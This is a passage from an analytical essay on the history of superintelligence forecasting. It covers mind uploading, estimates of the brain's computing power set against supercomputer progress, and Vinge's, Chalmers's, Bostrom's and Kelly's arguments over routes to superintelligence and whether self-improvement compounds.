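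Copies of an uploaded mind would not need to be educated separately, so the owner of one uploaded physicist could have a thousand fully trained ones the same afternoon. But they would all share the original's blind spots, so the thousandth copy would probably add less than a different person would.

Editing offers the largest gain and is the hardest to do. Moravec expected that people running at high speed would first make themselves less prone to boredom, because they would otherwise abandon long problems. They would also need more memory, since a month would feel like 83 years. Eventually they would take skills and memories from one another. But an editor who knew the strength of every connection in a brain would still not know which ones to change to make somebody better at mathematics. Two people's brains would also store the same skill in different connections, which is the problem Bernal's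 compound mind had.

Uploading would at least make it much easier to find out. A researcher could copy an upload, change one thing, test the result and go back to the saved version if it was worse. At a thousand times normal speed, an uploaded person could grow from birth to age 28 in about ten days, while Galton's breeder would have to wait 28 years. Such experiments would also be cruel, because many of the altered copies would be damaged people.

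### Hanson's economy and Egan's slow Copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen if uploads arrived before human-level AI. He compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding how it works, as long as he understands the language it is written in. Similarly, researchers could upload a brain without knowing how the whole brain thinks if they had a fast enough computer, a good model of how each small unit (such as a synapse or a cell) behaves, and a scan showing the state of every unit and its connections.

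Hanson's main conclusions follow from the fact that uploads can be copied. Suppose a computer able to run one upload rents for $4 an hour, and one uploaded contract lawyer thinks life is worth living if she has another $1 an hour to spend. Whenever legal work pays more than $5 an hour, someone can lend her the money for another copy and make a profit. The copies compete with one another and with everyone else until the wage is close to $5. If computers become cheaper, the wage falls again. Only a few people need to be willing to live on so little for wages to fall, and most contract lawyers would eventually be copies of one person.

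Selection would then work faster than it ever has on human beings. The most numerous uploads would be those who valued life even when it was hard, and who saw the loss of a short-lived copy much as a drinker sees a forgotten evening. Hanson argued that total wealth would still rise, so ordinary people could become richer if they owned shares, or if governments taxed the uploads and distributed the money. He advised readers to spread their investments.

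Hanson also calculated that if a brain needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second at normal speed, a body 7 millimetres tall could hold a molecular computer that ran an upload at 260 times that speed on about 16 watts. He thought billions of these people could live in one high-rise building with enough power and cooling. A billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to remove all of that energy as heat.

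The weakest part of Hanson's scenario is its premise. He said his belief that AI is difficult was an impression from nine years of research in the field, and AI has since advanced much faster than uploading.

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, also published in 1994, makes the opposite assumption about cost. Around 2050, even the richest uploads, called Copies, run 17 times slower than living people. They buy computing power on a world market, and poorer Copies run slower still. A Copy can edit its own personality, and one makes himself passionately interested in carving table legs. None of this produces a superintelligence, and a scientist would get less done as a Copy than alive, taking 17 years to do a year's work.

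Hanson's uploads run about 4,400 times faster than Egan's, but both could be copies of the same people. In a 1989 article, Moravec shows the cost of computing falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, getting from the speed of Egan's uploads to that of Hanson's would take 24 years of progress. Whether an upload counts as superintelligent therefore depends heavily on the price of computers.

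### Whether the patient survives

Moravec himself stated the most common objection to uploading, which is that even a perfect copy is a new person, and if the process destroys the original, the original has died. He called this view "body identity" and argued instead for "pattern identity", which holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and survives as long as those continue.

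Moravec compared a person to a message. A sentence printed in many books is still one sentence, and it survives until the last copy is gone. He thought that if a machine made two copies of someone and immediately destroyed one, nobody would have died, because the other could still do everything the lost one would have done. But if the copies first lived separately for a year, they would have become different people, and destroying one would be murder.

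The comparison assumes the point in dispute. People treat two printed copies of a sentence as the same sentence, but they treat identical twins as two people from the beginning. A man who woke up after a harmless scan and met his copy would have good reason to object if the surgeon then proposed to kill him. Moravec's gradual operation makes this objection less vivid, but the final program could be identical to one made by an instant scan, so it is hard to see why the patient would survive one procedure and not the other.

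Egan took the pattern view to an extreme in his novel. Paul Durham runs moments of his Copy's life out of order and on computers scattered around the world, and the Copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that a mind does not need a computer, because its pattern already exists in the random dust of the universe. Some readers will accept this, and others will conclude that a mind must be more than a pattern.

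This dispute matters greatly to anyone who wants to avoid death, as Martin did, but it has no bearing on what the upload can do. If the copy of a physicist discovers a new law, the law is just as useful whether the copy is the same person or a new one. Whether the upload is conscious doesn't affect its abilities either. Hanson noted that an accurate model would behave as if it had feelings even if it had none. Doubts about survival might discourage volunteers, but few would be needed, because one volunteer could be copied a million times.

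The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce. If he is right, an upload could not match the brain's abilities, however fast its computer was. Hanson thought Penrose's theory extremely unlikely, Bostrom found it implausible, and few neuroscientists accept it. Those who estimated the brain's computing power assumed that the theory is wrong.

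### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec came to the question of computing power through his work on robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his programs of the early 1970s were hopelessly slow, while his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough and only new theories were missing. In the 1978 article, Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that can change a thousand times a second. For a brain of 40 billion neurons, that gives 40 trillion changes a second, about a million times the power of the laboratory's computer.

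That method counts how often the parts change without asking what they achieve. In *Mind Children* Moravec used a better one, based on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each reports on one small patch of the image, for example whether it contains an edge or something moving. Each reports about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such report, so:

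1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec then had to scale up from the retina to the brain. The brain had about 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are small. He chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10¹³ instructions a second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), he used the volume ratio of 100,000 and got 10¹⁴. In 2004 he recalled basing the earlier figure on the number of neurons, but that ratio would have given 10¹². Volume is a reasonable choice if larger neurons do more computation, though Moravec had no direct evidence of how much more.

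Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

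The retina was a sensible place to start because physiologists knew what it did and programmers had written programs for the same task. But it does more than detect edges and movement. In 2016, Thomas Baden and colleagues identified more than 30 types of output signal in the mouse retina, so 100 instructions for each signal may be too few.

A much larger uncertainty is how closely a program has to imitate the individual cells. John Stevens estimated in a 1985 article for *Byte* that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity. The article is quoted in a Physics Forums thread titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, after Moravec's paper. If the simulation took three minutes, simulating 10 million such cells in real time would require 180 billion Crays. Moravec thought a single Cray 2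 could do the work of the entire retina.

Both men could be right, because they were describing different tasks. Stevens wanted to reproduce the electrical behaviour of each cell in full, and Moravec wanted to produce the same outputs by any efficient method. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows only 1,000 for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. The estimate applies to a program written by someone who knows what each group of about a thousand neurons does. Someone making an upload by Hanson's method would copy the cells without that knowledge. Moravec's best-known number is therefore more relevant to AI than to the operation he described.

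### Counting synapses

Bostrom's 1998 paper set an approximate upper limit by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second = 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second

He allowed about 5 bits for each signal and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so repeat one another's work. But he noted that researchers might have to build a whole working brain before they could learn how to simplify a group of neurons, in which case the lower requirement would not help them build the first one.

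The firing rate could explain most of the gap between the two estimates. AI Impacts put the average rate at 0.1 to 2 times a second, and at those rates Bostrom's multiplication gives 5 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Moravec's figure lies within that range. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a simulation may also have to do computation for neurons that aren't firing.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these calculations to a much wider public. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he reduced the figure to 10¹⁶ for a machine that matched the brain's abilities, but allowed 10¹⁹ for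 a copy of a particular person. He expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and uploading to succeed by the end of the 2030s.

Henry Markram's Blue Brain project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer that performed 22.8 trillion operations a second. From this, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at the same level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. His figure is correct for 10 billion neurons, but with the 100 billion he had used in 1998 it would be about 2 × 10²⁰.

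### When computers reached the estimates

For each of these estimates, the table gives the year when the fastest supercomputer first reached that speed on the standard test, which measures how quickly a computer solves a large set of equations.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Basis | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina × 10,000 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina × 100,000 | 2005 |
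| Hanson, 1994 | 10¹⁵ | Assumed | 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Connections | 2013 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Synapses | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 2005 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Detailed neurons | Not by 2025 |

The hardware forecasts of the late 1990s were mostly accurate. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ calculations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and they did. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s, and in 2022 a graphics card that sold for $1,599 could perform about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. Kurzweil was only a few years early about supercomputers but much too optimistic about home computers. In 2020 a $1,000 computer was still a few hundred times slower than he had predicted.

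Moravec's 1978 forecast was much worse. He had expected a million dollars to buy the power of a brain within ten years, but in the late 1980s the fastest supercomputers performed only about a billion instructions a second. For decades, AI researchers used machines that performed about a million instructions a second, because their budgets fell as quickly as computer prices.

In October 2005 Bostrom added a note to his paper reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had treated software as a separate problem in the paper, guessing that neuroscientists would know enough to solve it by about 2012, and had never claimed that fast enough hardware would automatically bring a breakthrough. In 2008 he gave superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by 2033.

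The estimates also left out training. They covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but a machine that learns has to be trained first. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Even if researchers had known exactly how to build it in 2005, training it on Blue Gene/L would have taken 38 years. McCarthy was therefore wrong to think that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for the methods that eventually succeeded, and Moravec was right to insist that much faster ones were needed.

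Computer speed has been a far poorer guide to uploading. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, and biologists published a nearly complete map of them in 1986. Simulating its nervous system would take about 3.5 million operations a second by Bostrom's method, assuming 100 signals a second for each synapse and 5 bits for each signal. That is a tiny fraction of what the supercomputers of the time could do. Nearly twenty years later, nobody had produced a simulated worm that behaved like a living one. The map showed which neurons were connected but not how strongly they affected one another, so researchers lacked a model of each unit and a record of its state, two items on Hanson's list that a faster computer could not supply.

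If the missing knowledge comes late, the world will already have far more computing power than the first upload needs. A writer for the Foresight Institute raised the same possibility for AI, asking what would happen if somebody discovered how to build it after the hardware had become "cheap and plentiful". By 2024 the largest AI data centres could in theory perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, although at lower precision than in the supercomputer test. If an upload needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom estimated, one such centre could run a thousand uploads at normal speed, or perhaps a single upload a thousand times faster.

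## Which version could be built first: the comparisons of 1993–2017

Moravec and Hanson each worked out one route in detail and gave the others little attention. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set several side by side. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University as well as writing fiction, and he presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. It lists four ways to produce a mind above the human level:

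- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might wake up, together with the people who use them.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he based his forecast on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that now has four years left. He named dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising it within thirty years.

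Vinge also described what failure would look like. At a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people assumed, in which case computers could be ten billion times too slow. If that second group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the design of ever more complex chips. This levelling-off did not happen. Clock speeds stalled around 2005, when faster chips began to run too hot, but the fastest supercomputers became about a thousand times faster between 2005 and 2018.

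### The easier road

Vinge argued that intelligence amplification, which raises people's problem-solving power with tools, drugs, implants or computers, was very likely "a much easier road" than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, whereas AI researchers would first have to find out what a mind is. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He expected the internet to advance fastest and thought it might bring the singularity before anything else did.

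One of his suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers tried it within a few years, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online event that grandmasters had also entered. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner added very little. This is a problem for amplification in general, because if the computer keeps improving and the person doesn't, the person contributes less and less until the computer is doing nearly all the work.

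Implants might avoid this by improving the person. Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that surgeons might not need to choose its target neurons precisely, because people could learn to use it. Connecting to the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but would require a huge web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be harder still. He suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them.

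Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. Enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and they would be competitive, which a machine built from nothing might not be.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument for an intelligence explosion so that an opponent would have to say which part was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He suggests that AI++ should be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are:

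1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers chose generous periods. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Unlike Vinge, he did not trust forecasts based on hardware, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

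He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, if the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, even if it fails on almost every other planet. Bostrom gives the same warning in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes on his book for the online group that Katja Grace ran.

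The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because conceiving children more effectively does not make them more intelligent. Emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better scan only gives a more faithful copy of the same mind. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible, because researchers can improve the program, the learning method or the selection. Chalmers therefore expected emulation to need help from another method before it produced AI+, though fast emulated researchers might find that method sooner.

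He treated brain enhancement similarly. Drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants might produce people who then discovered better enhancements. But as long as the brain kept its biological core, its speed and structure would limit the result, so enhancement was likely to be "at best a first stage".

The third premise is the weakest. It depends on an assumption that Chalmers identified and called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

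Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than shrink. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The example shows that people below a certain level of ability may achieve nothing in a field. But the thesis requires that someone slightly cleverer than Turing would have designed a proportionately better computer, which the example does not show.

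Chalmers thought the argument was most likely to fail through a lack of will. People might refuse to build AI+, or the first AI+ might decline to build its own replacement. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would build AI+ first.

### Bostrom's five routes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the routes more thoroughly than Vinge or Chalmers did. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), reports that Bostrom concluded AI was the most plausible of the five. His reasons had more to do with how capable machines could become than with any knowledge of how to build a superintelligent one.

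Bostrom expected learning, handling uncertainty and forming concepts to be central to a human-level AI. It might start as a "seed AI", a modest program able to improve its own design. Nobody yet had a design, so progress could be slow for decades and then sudden. One fallback was to repeat evolution inside a computer, but he calculated that this would take more computing power than would be available for at least a century.

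A participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion gave Bostrom's estimate as between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a year. Supercomputers bought for $500 billion would have provided about 10²⁰ operations a second, which was too few by ten to twenty orders of magnitude. The participant then suggested some shortcuts. Natural selection tries changes blindly, so replacing it with the usual method of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust every connection at once, might reduce the computation by a factor of ten billion. Testing each candidate for an hour instead of a lifetime might reduce it by another factor of 100,000. Together these would bring the low end of the estimate within the $500 billion budget. Another participant replied that computing power was the easy part, since nobody knew which tests would select for general intelligence.

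Whole brain emulation needs better scanners, software and computers rather than a theory of intelligence, and Bostrom thought steady improvement could deliver them by very roughly the middle of the century. Microscopes could already show single atoms, far more detail than emulation needs, but they were much too slow to scan a whole brain. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed experts on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors chose emulation, while 46% of those at conferences on general AI did. The physicist Richard Jones argued that an emulation would have to model the brain down to its molecules, which would make it infeasible.

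For biological cognition, Bostrom expected only modest gains from better nutrition and much larger ones from genetics. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Only the last embryo would have to grow up, which would avoid a 28-year wait between rounds. Technicians might also "spell-check" a genome by removing the harmful mutations that everyone carries. According to *SRG 4*, the same group's notes on the next part of the chapter, Bostrom thought such methods might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The main obstacle in 2014 was that the known genetic variants predicted only 1 or 2% of the differences in people's test scores. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarizes his view that biological enhancement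 could lead to a weak form of superintelligence.

A network of people could become more capable through faster communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways of pooling what its members know. Bostrom considered the internet a candidate. He noted that organisations were already improving gradually, and expected this mainly to speed up work on AI and emulation. One reader in the *SRG 4* discussion doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent. Another answered that a team of people with better and better AI had no upper limit. A stronger argument, in support of the first reader, was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

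Like Vinge, Bostrom took the number of routes as a reason to expect that one would work. This is sound only if the routes can fail separately. If each of the five has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five depend entirely on the same uncertain fact, such as whether minds much better than ours are possible, the chance stays at 30%. The true figure must lie between the two, since emulation does not need a theory of intelligence and AI does not need a brain scanner.

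### Why implants add little

Bostrom was much more pessimistic than Vinge about brain-computer interfaces. Surgery carries serious health risks, and an electrode in the optic nerve is unnecessary for receiving a million bits a second because the eyes already do that safely. Bostrom also thought the delay came from the brain having to make sense of the information, so supplying data faster would not help unless the rest of the brain improved too.

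Later research supports him. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour as a whole reflects only about 10. At 10 bits a second for sixteen waking hours a day, a person would need a year to get through about 26 megabytes, which Vinge's optic link could deliver in three and a half minutes.

An implant could still have some benefits despite this figure. People find it useful to type faster, which suggests that the speed of their output sometimes limits them, and an implant could also bring up a fact sooner than a search engine does. These are conveniences, but neither enables anyone to understand what they previously could not.

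Downloading knowledge directly from one brain to another would do more. Bostrom thought this was infeasible because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Bernal's compound mind had the same difficulty.

### The higher ceiling

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates two questions: how much more capable than people an AI could become, and how quickly it could get there. Bostrom's comparison of brains with computers, which AI Impacts reprints, mostly concerns the first question.

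He began with speed. Since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, anything a person does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division. A processor can run long chains of steps very quickly, which is an advantage because many useful algorithms cannot be split into parallel pieces.

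*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, assumes that it takes a thousand transistor operations to match one neural operation, since a processor cycle does less than a neuron firing. A transistor that switched a billion times a second would then still be 10,000 times as fast as a neuron firing 100 times a second. But the figure of a thousand is a guess, and Stevens's simulated retinal cell would have run far slower than a real one. It is therefore much safer to assume a speed advantage for an AI with its own design than for an upload.

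Because signal delay limits a system's size, Bostrom asked how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. A nerve signal moving at 120 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the largest brain within this limit would be a ball 60 centimetres across. Its volume would be 0.11 cubic metres, about 85 times that of a human brain. Signals in optical fibre would allow a ball more than 1,000 kilometres across, as big as a dwarf planet.

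The calculation is correct, but the biological limit depends strongly on the speed chosen. At 6 metres a second, the top of the range that van Blooijs and colleagues measured over longer connections, the ball would be 3 centimetres across, and a human brain would already be too big to meet the 10-millisecond limit. People evidently think well enough with longer delays, so intelligence does not require delays that short. A bigger brain would still need either slower thoughts or thicker fibres, as Stapledon's would have.

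Computers have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that a computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections if they are all to communicate quickly. Linking every pair among 1,000 processors takes 499,500 connections, and among 2,000 it takes almost two million. As machines grow, a larger share of their resources therefore goes to communication. An engineer would run into this wiring problem long before reaching the dwarf-planet limit set by physics.

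People can hold only four or five items in working memory at a time. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone. More storage alone would not make a machine wiser, but a larger working memory might let it grasp all at once relationships that a person has to work through piece by piece.

The advantages of software may be larger. Digital minds would be easy to edit and copy. A billion copies of an AI could pool their knowledge every hour, which first-generation uploads could not do because their memories would be in incompatible formats. Copies with the same goal would also avoid much of the quarrelling that holds back human organisations. A designer could give a machine special circuits for programming or business strategy, like those that make seeing feel effortless to people.

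In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023), a pioneer of neural networks, explains that the same model can run on different machines only because their chips are made very precisely and use a lot of power. Hardware that exploited the quirks of its own components, as a brain does, could use far less energy, but what it learned would be tied to that one piece of hardware and lost with it. The brain's reliance on its own components therefore lets it run on 20 watts but also prevents what it learns from being copied as easily as a computer model.

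### Better researchers

If machines can ultimately become more intelligent than enhanced people, enhanced people can't stay ahead of them for long. Bostrom still thought biological enhancement might matter a great deal, because cleverer people would do better research. In his article for The Conversation, he called this perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He thought it worth having a more competent generation in charge when the machines arrived, even if enhancement made them arrive sooner.

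The plan is sensible, but its weakness is timing. The article cites a survey in which leading researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. A child conceived in 2014 would be 28 in 2042. That would leave about eight years to contribute before 2050, but if the machines came much earlier, the child would still be in school.

### Kelly's objections

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine *Wired*, rejected the whole comparison. He argued that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Zoologists have no single measure for ranking an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly thought the belief in a ladder of minds was left over from the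 Great Chain of Being.

Kelly added that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outdo people at every physical task, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expected AI to develop the same way, into many kinds of alien mind, each better than people at something.

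The first half of the argument does not count against Bostrom's definition, which does not refer to a scale. If one mind greatly outperforms another in virtually every field, it is superior however anyone weighs the fields. Chalmers had also shown in 2010 that an intelligence explosion does not require a general quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of it, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as science. He left open whether that link exists.

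Trade-offs are a better objection, because they could prevent any one mind from outdoing people at everything. They are severe when resources are fixed, as in a human brain. But a computer's owner can add hardware, and can store a thousand specialised programs and run whichever one is needed, whereas a crane cannot also work as a lathe. Within six years of Kelly's essay, a single language model could translate, write software and pass a bar exam. It was not the best at every one of these tasks, but it was already much more general than the machines of the industrial revolution.

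Kelly also asked why intelligence should have no limit, when every other physical quantity has one, and why we should not be that limit. He was right that nothing suggests intelligence is unlimited, but superintelligence only requires some room above us. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* replies that no natural law makes human intelligence the maximum possible. Average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which would be odd if people were already at a maximum. Bostrom has an even better answer. As soon as some animal became intelligent enough to build a civilisation, it would start building one, so its intelligence should be close to the minimum required.

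Kelly's third argument is that the material a mind runs on matters. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. A process that runs well in brain tissue might therefore be hopelessly slow in silicon, and producing tissue similar enough to the brain would cost more than having a child. This is a serious difficulty for emulation, but for AI it implies only that machines will think differently from people, which Kelly regarded as their chief advantage.

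Kelly found that the money and computing power going into AI were growing exponentially, but he found no sign that the results were. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so researchers can expect to add levels at a steady pace. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. He was right, but steady progress would still take machines past people eventually, as long as computing power kept growing.

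His last objection, to what he called "thinkism", is the strongest. Nobody can cure ageing by thinking alone, because researchers have to wait to see how cells respond. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check in the real world that the omission does not matter.

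A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much this costs. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking became a thousand times faster, a project that is half thinking and half waiting would finish only about twice as fast. One that is 90% thinking would finish about ten times as fast, and one that is 99% thinking about 91 times as fast. Kelly's point therefore applies strongly to medicine and hardly at all to mathematics. Programming, which an AI would use to improve itself, is close to mathematics in this respect, although the largest models still take months to train. The calculation above also leaves out that a cleverer scientist may choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

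*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply published by the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton University, found Kelly's case unconvincing. His argument is unconvincing as a case against superintelligence, but he gave good reasons to expect uneven progress and to doubt that every field would be transformed at once.

### Whether improvement compounds

Other critics accepted that machines could surpass people and doubted that they would do so suddenly. Bostrom had expressed the pace of improvement as a fraction:

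rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

The fraction gives a meaning to k, the exponent in the growth equation that determines whether Good's machines produce an intelligence explosion. If effort is proportional to the system's capability after the crossover, k is 1 (exponential growth) when recalcitrance is constant and 0 (steady progress) when recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability. For k to exceed 1, recalcitrance would have to fall, or effort would have to grow faster than capability, for example because more capable machines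 earned the money to run more copies of themselves.

Brundage collects three doubts. Grace looked for evidence that effort drives progress and found surprisingly little sign of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and how fast it later improved. This finding weakens the formula, but funding is a rough measure of effort, and no technology before AI could do its own research.

Hanson objected to the idea that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. He regarded intelligence as a large collection of separate mental tools, so "there's no one place to improve it". Suppose a project makes 1% of the world's advances in AI, and its own AI makes it ten times as productive. Its share would rise to about 9%, and everyone else together would still make ten times as much progress. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a small team, but not against superintelligence,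 which could equally well come from the whole industry.

The neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He thought this might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. Elephants are a poor example, since nearly all their neurons are in the cerebellum, but such a limit is possible. Bengio imagined that computers might end up about as clever as people, with much quicker access to knowledge. Such computers could still be fast and numerous, and Chalmers had argued that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

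These doubts did not settle the matter. The philosopher David Thorstad, a later critic of the singularity hypothesis, wrote that a "nontrivial minority" of current AI researchers endorse it.

### The verdicts compared

The writers agreed more about what the routes would lead to than about which was easiest. The table gives each writer's verdict and its basis.

| Route | Writer | Verdict | What it rested on |
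|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Vinge | Possible, but harder than amplification | Hardware trend; nobody yet understood minds |
| AI | Chalmers | More likely than not to reach human level by 2100, then go further | People can keep improving programs and learning methods |
| AI | Bostrom | Most plausible route, with the highest ceiling | Speed, size, copying and editing |
| AI | Kelly | Better than people at many things, never at everything | Trade-offs between abilities |
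| Emulation | Chalmers | Human level, but not beyond it without another method | A better copy is no cleverer |
| Emulation | Bostrom | Feasible by very roughly 2050 | Steady progress in scanning, modelling and computing |
| Emulation | Kelly | Limited by cost | Silicon is a poor match for living tissue |
| Biology | Vinge | Possible | Hope of future discoveries |
| Biology | Chalmers | A first stage at best | Limits of the brain's speed and structure |
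| Biology | Bostrom | A weak superintelligence, and better researchers | Repeated genetic selection |
| Interfaces | Vinge | Easier than pure AI | The brain already does the hard part |
| Interfaces | Bostrom | Unlikely | Surgical risk; senses already work well; slow processing inside the brain |
| Networks | Vinge | The internet might get there first | Rapid growth in connections and computing |
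| Networks | Bostrom | Gradual gains that help the other routes | Better communication and organisation |

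## Selecting, editing and wiring human brains, 2014–2026

Bostrom ranked biology below AI, but he expected more from genetic selection than from any other change to the human brain. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), he and Carl Shulman estimated the effects of couples producing several embryos by IVF, testing the DNA of each and implanting the one with the best genetic score for intelligence. They expected this to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over the next 50 years.

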